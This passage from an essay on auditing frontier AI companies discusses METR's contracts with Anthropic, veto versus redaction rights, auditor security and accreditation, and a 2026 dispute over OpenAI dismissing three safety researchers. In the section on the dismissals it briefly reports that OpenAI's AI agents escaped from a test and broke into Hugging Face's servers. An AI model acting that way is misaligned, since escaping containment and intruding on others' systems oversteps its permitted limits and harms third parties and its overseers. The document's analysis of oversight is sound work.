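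Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its study at Anthropic, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. METR still needs companies to give it access, and a company that disliked one review could choose not to ask for another. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for the most lenient terms. It also recommends a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry.

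Contracts can restrict what an auditor publishes. For METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto publication. METR rephrased one minor point in that review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had the same powers over a shorter review in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the internal version of the Risk Report. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

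A veto is worse than a redaction, even if the company never uses it, because readers can see a marked gap in a review but may never hear of a review that the company stopped. If a company allowed seven favourable reviews and vetoed three critical ones, readers would see only the favourable ones. Anthropic reduced this danger for the Opus 4.6 review by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing appeared. METR said at the time that it wanted future contracts to allow redactions but no general veto. Its November study describes only a right to redact.

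Auditors can also leak. An auditor who works with four rival developers may hold secrets from all of them, and her security may be weaker than theirs. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Auditors can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive files on the company's premises and by limiting who sees them, as METR did when it initially restricted Anthropic's unredacted report to a small team. Neither measure prevents leaks by careless people who have access.

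Finally, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. This is a gain if the auditor has less to hide and her reputation depends on being right. The gain is smaller if only a few organisations do the work, since they may share blind spots and often former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues propose that a government-approved body inspect the auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States. A cheaper check would be to let a second auditor read the evidence behind the most disputed findings.

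### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors who interview a company's staff need them to feel safe talking. In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of whether staff feel safe doing so. The company had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate after its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

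OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for a breach of trust. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It has not disclosed the specific violations.

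The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. Their joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

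The three also deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. In the letter they say the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak, and they worry that OpenAI may use the affair to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. Later, on 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. This is some evidence that OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, but the testing may have taken place before the dismissals.

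Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing a personnel file, and an employee's contact with an auditor doesn't excuse every breach of confidentiality. But staff who read that a colleague lost his job over his communication with METR may say less to the next auditor, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear protections for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, which would help with the most serious cases. For everyday work, a written agreement could list what employees may show an auditor and whom to ask when unsure. OpenAI could also let someone independent read the investigation file and report whether it supports the company's statement, without publishing the file.
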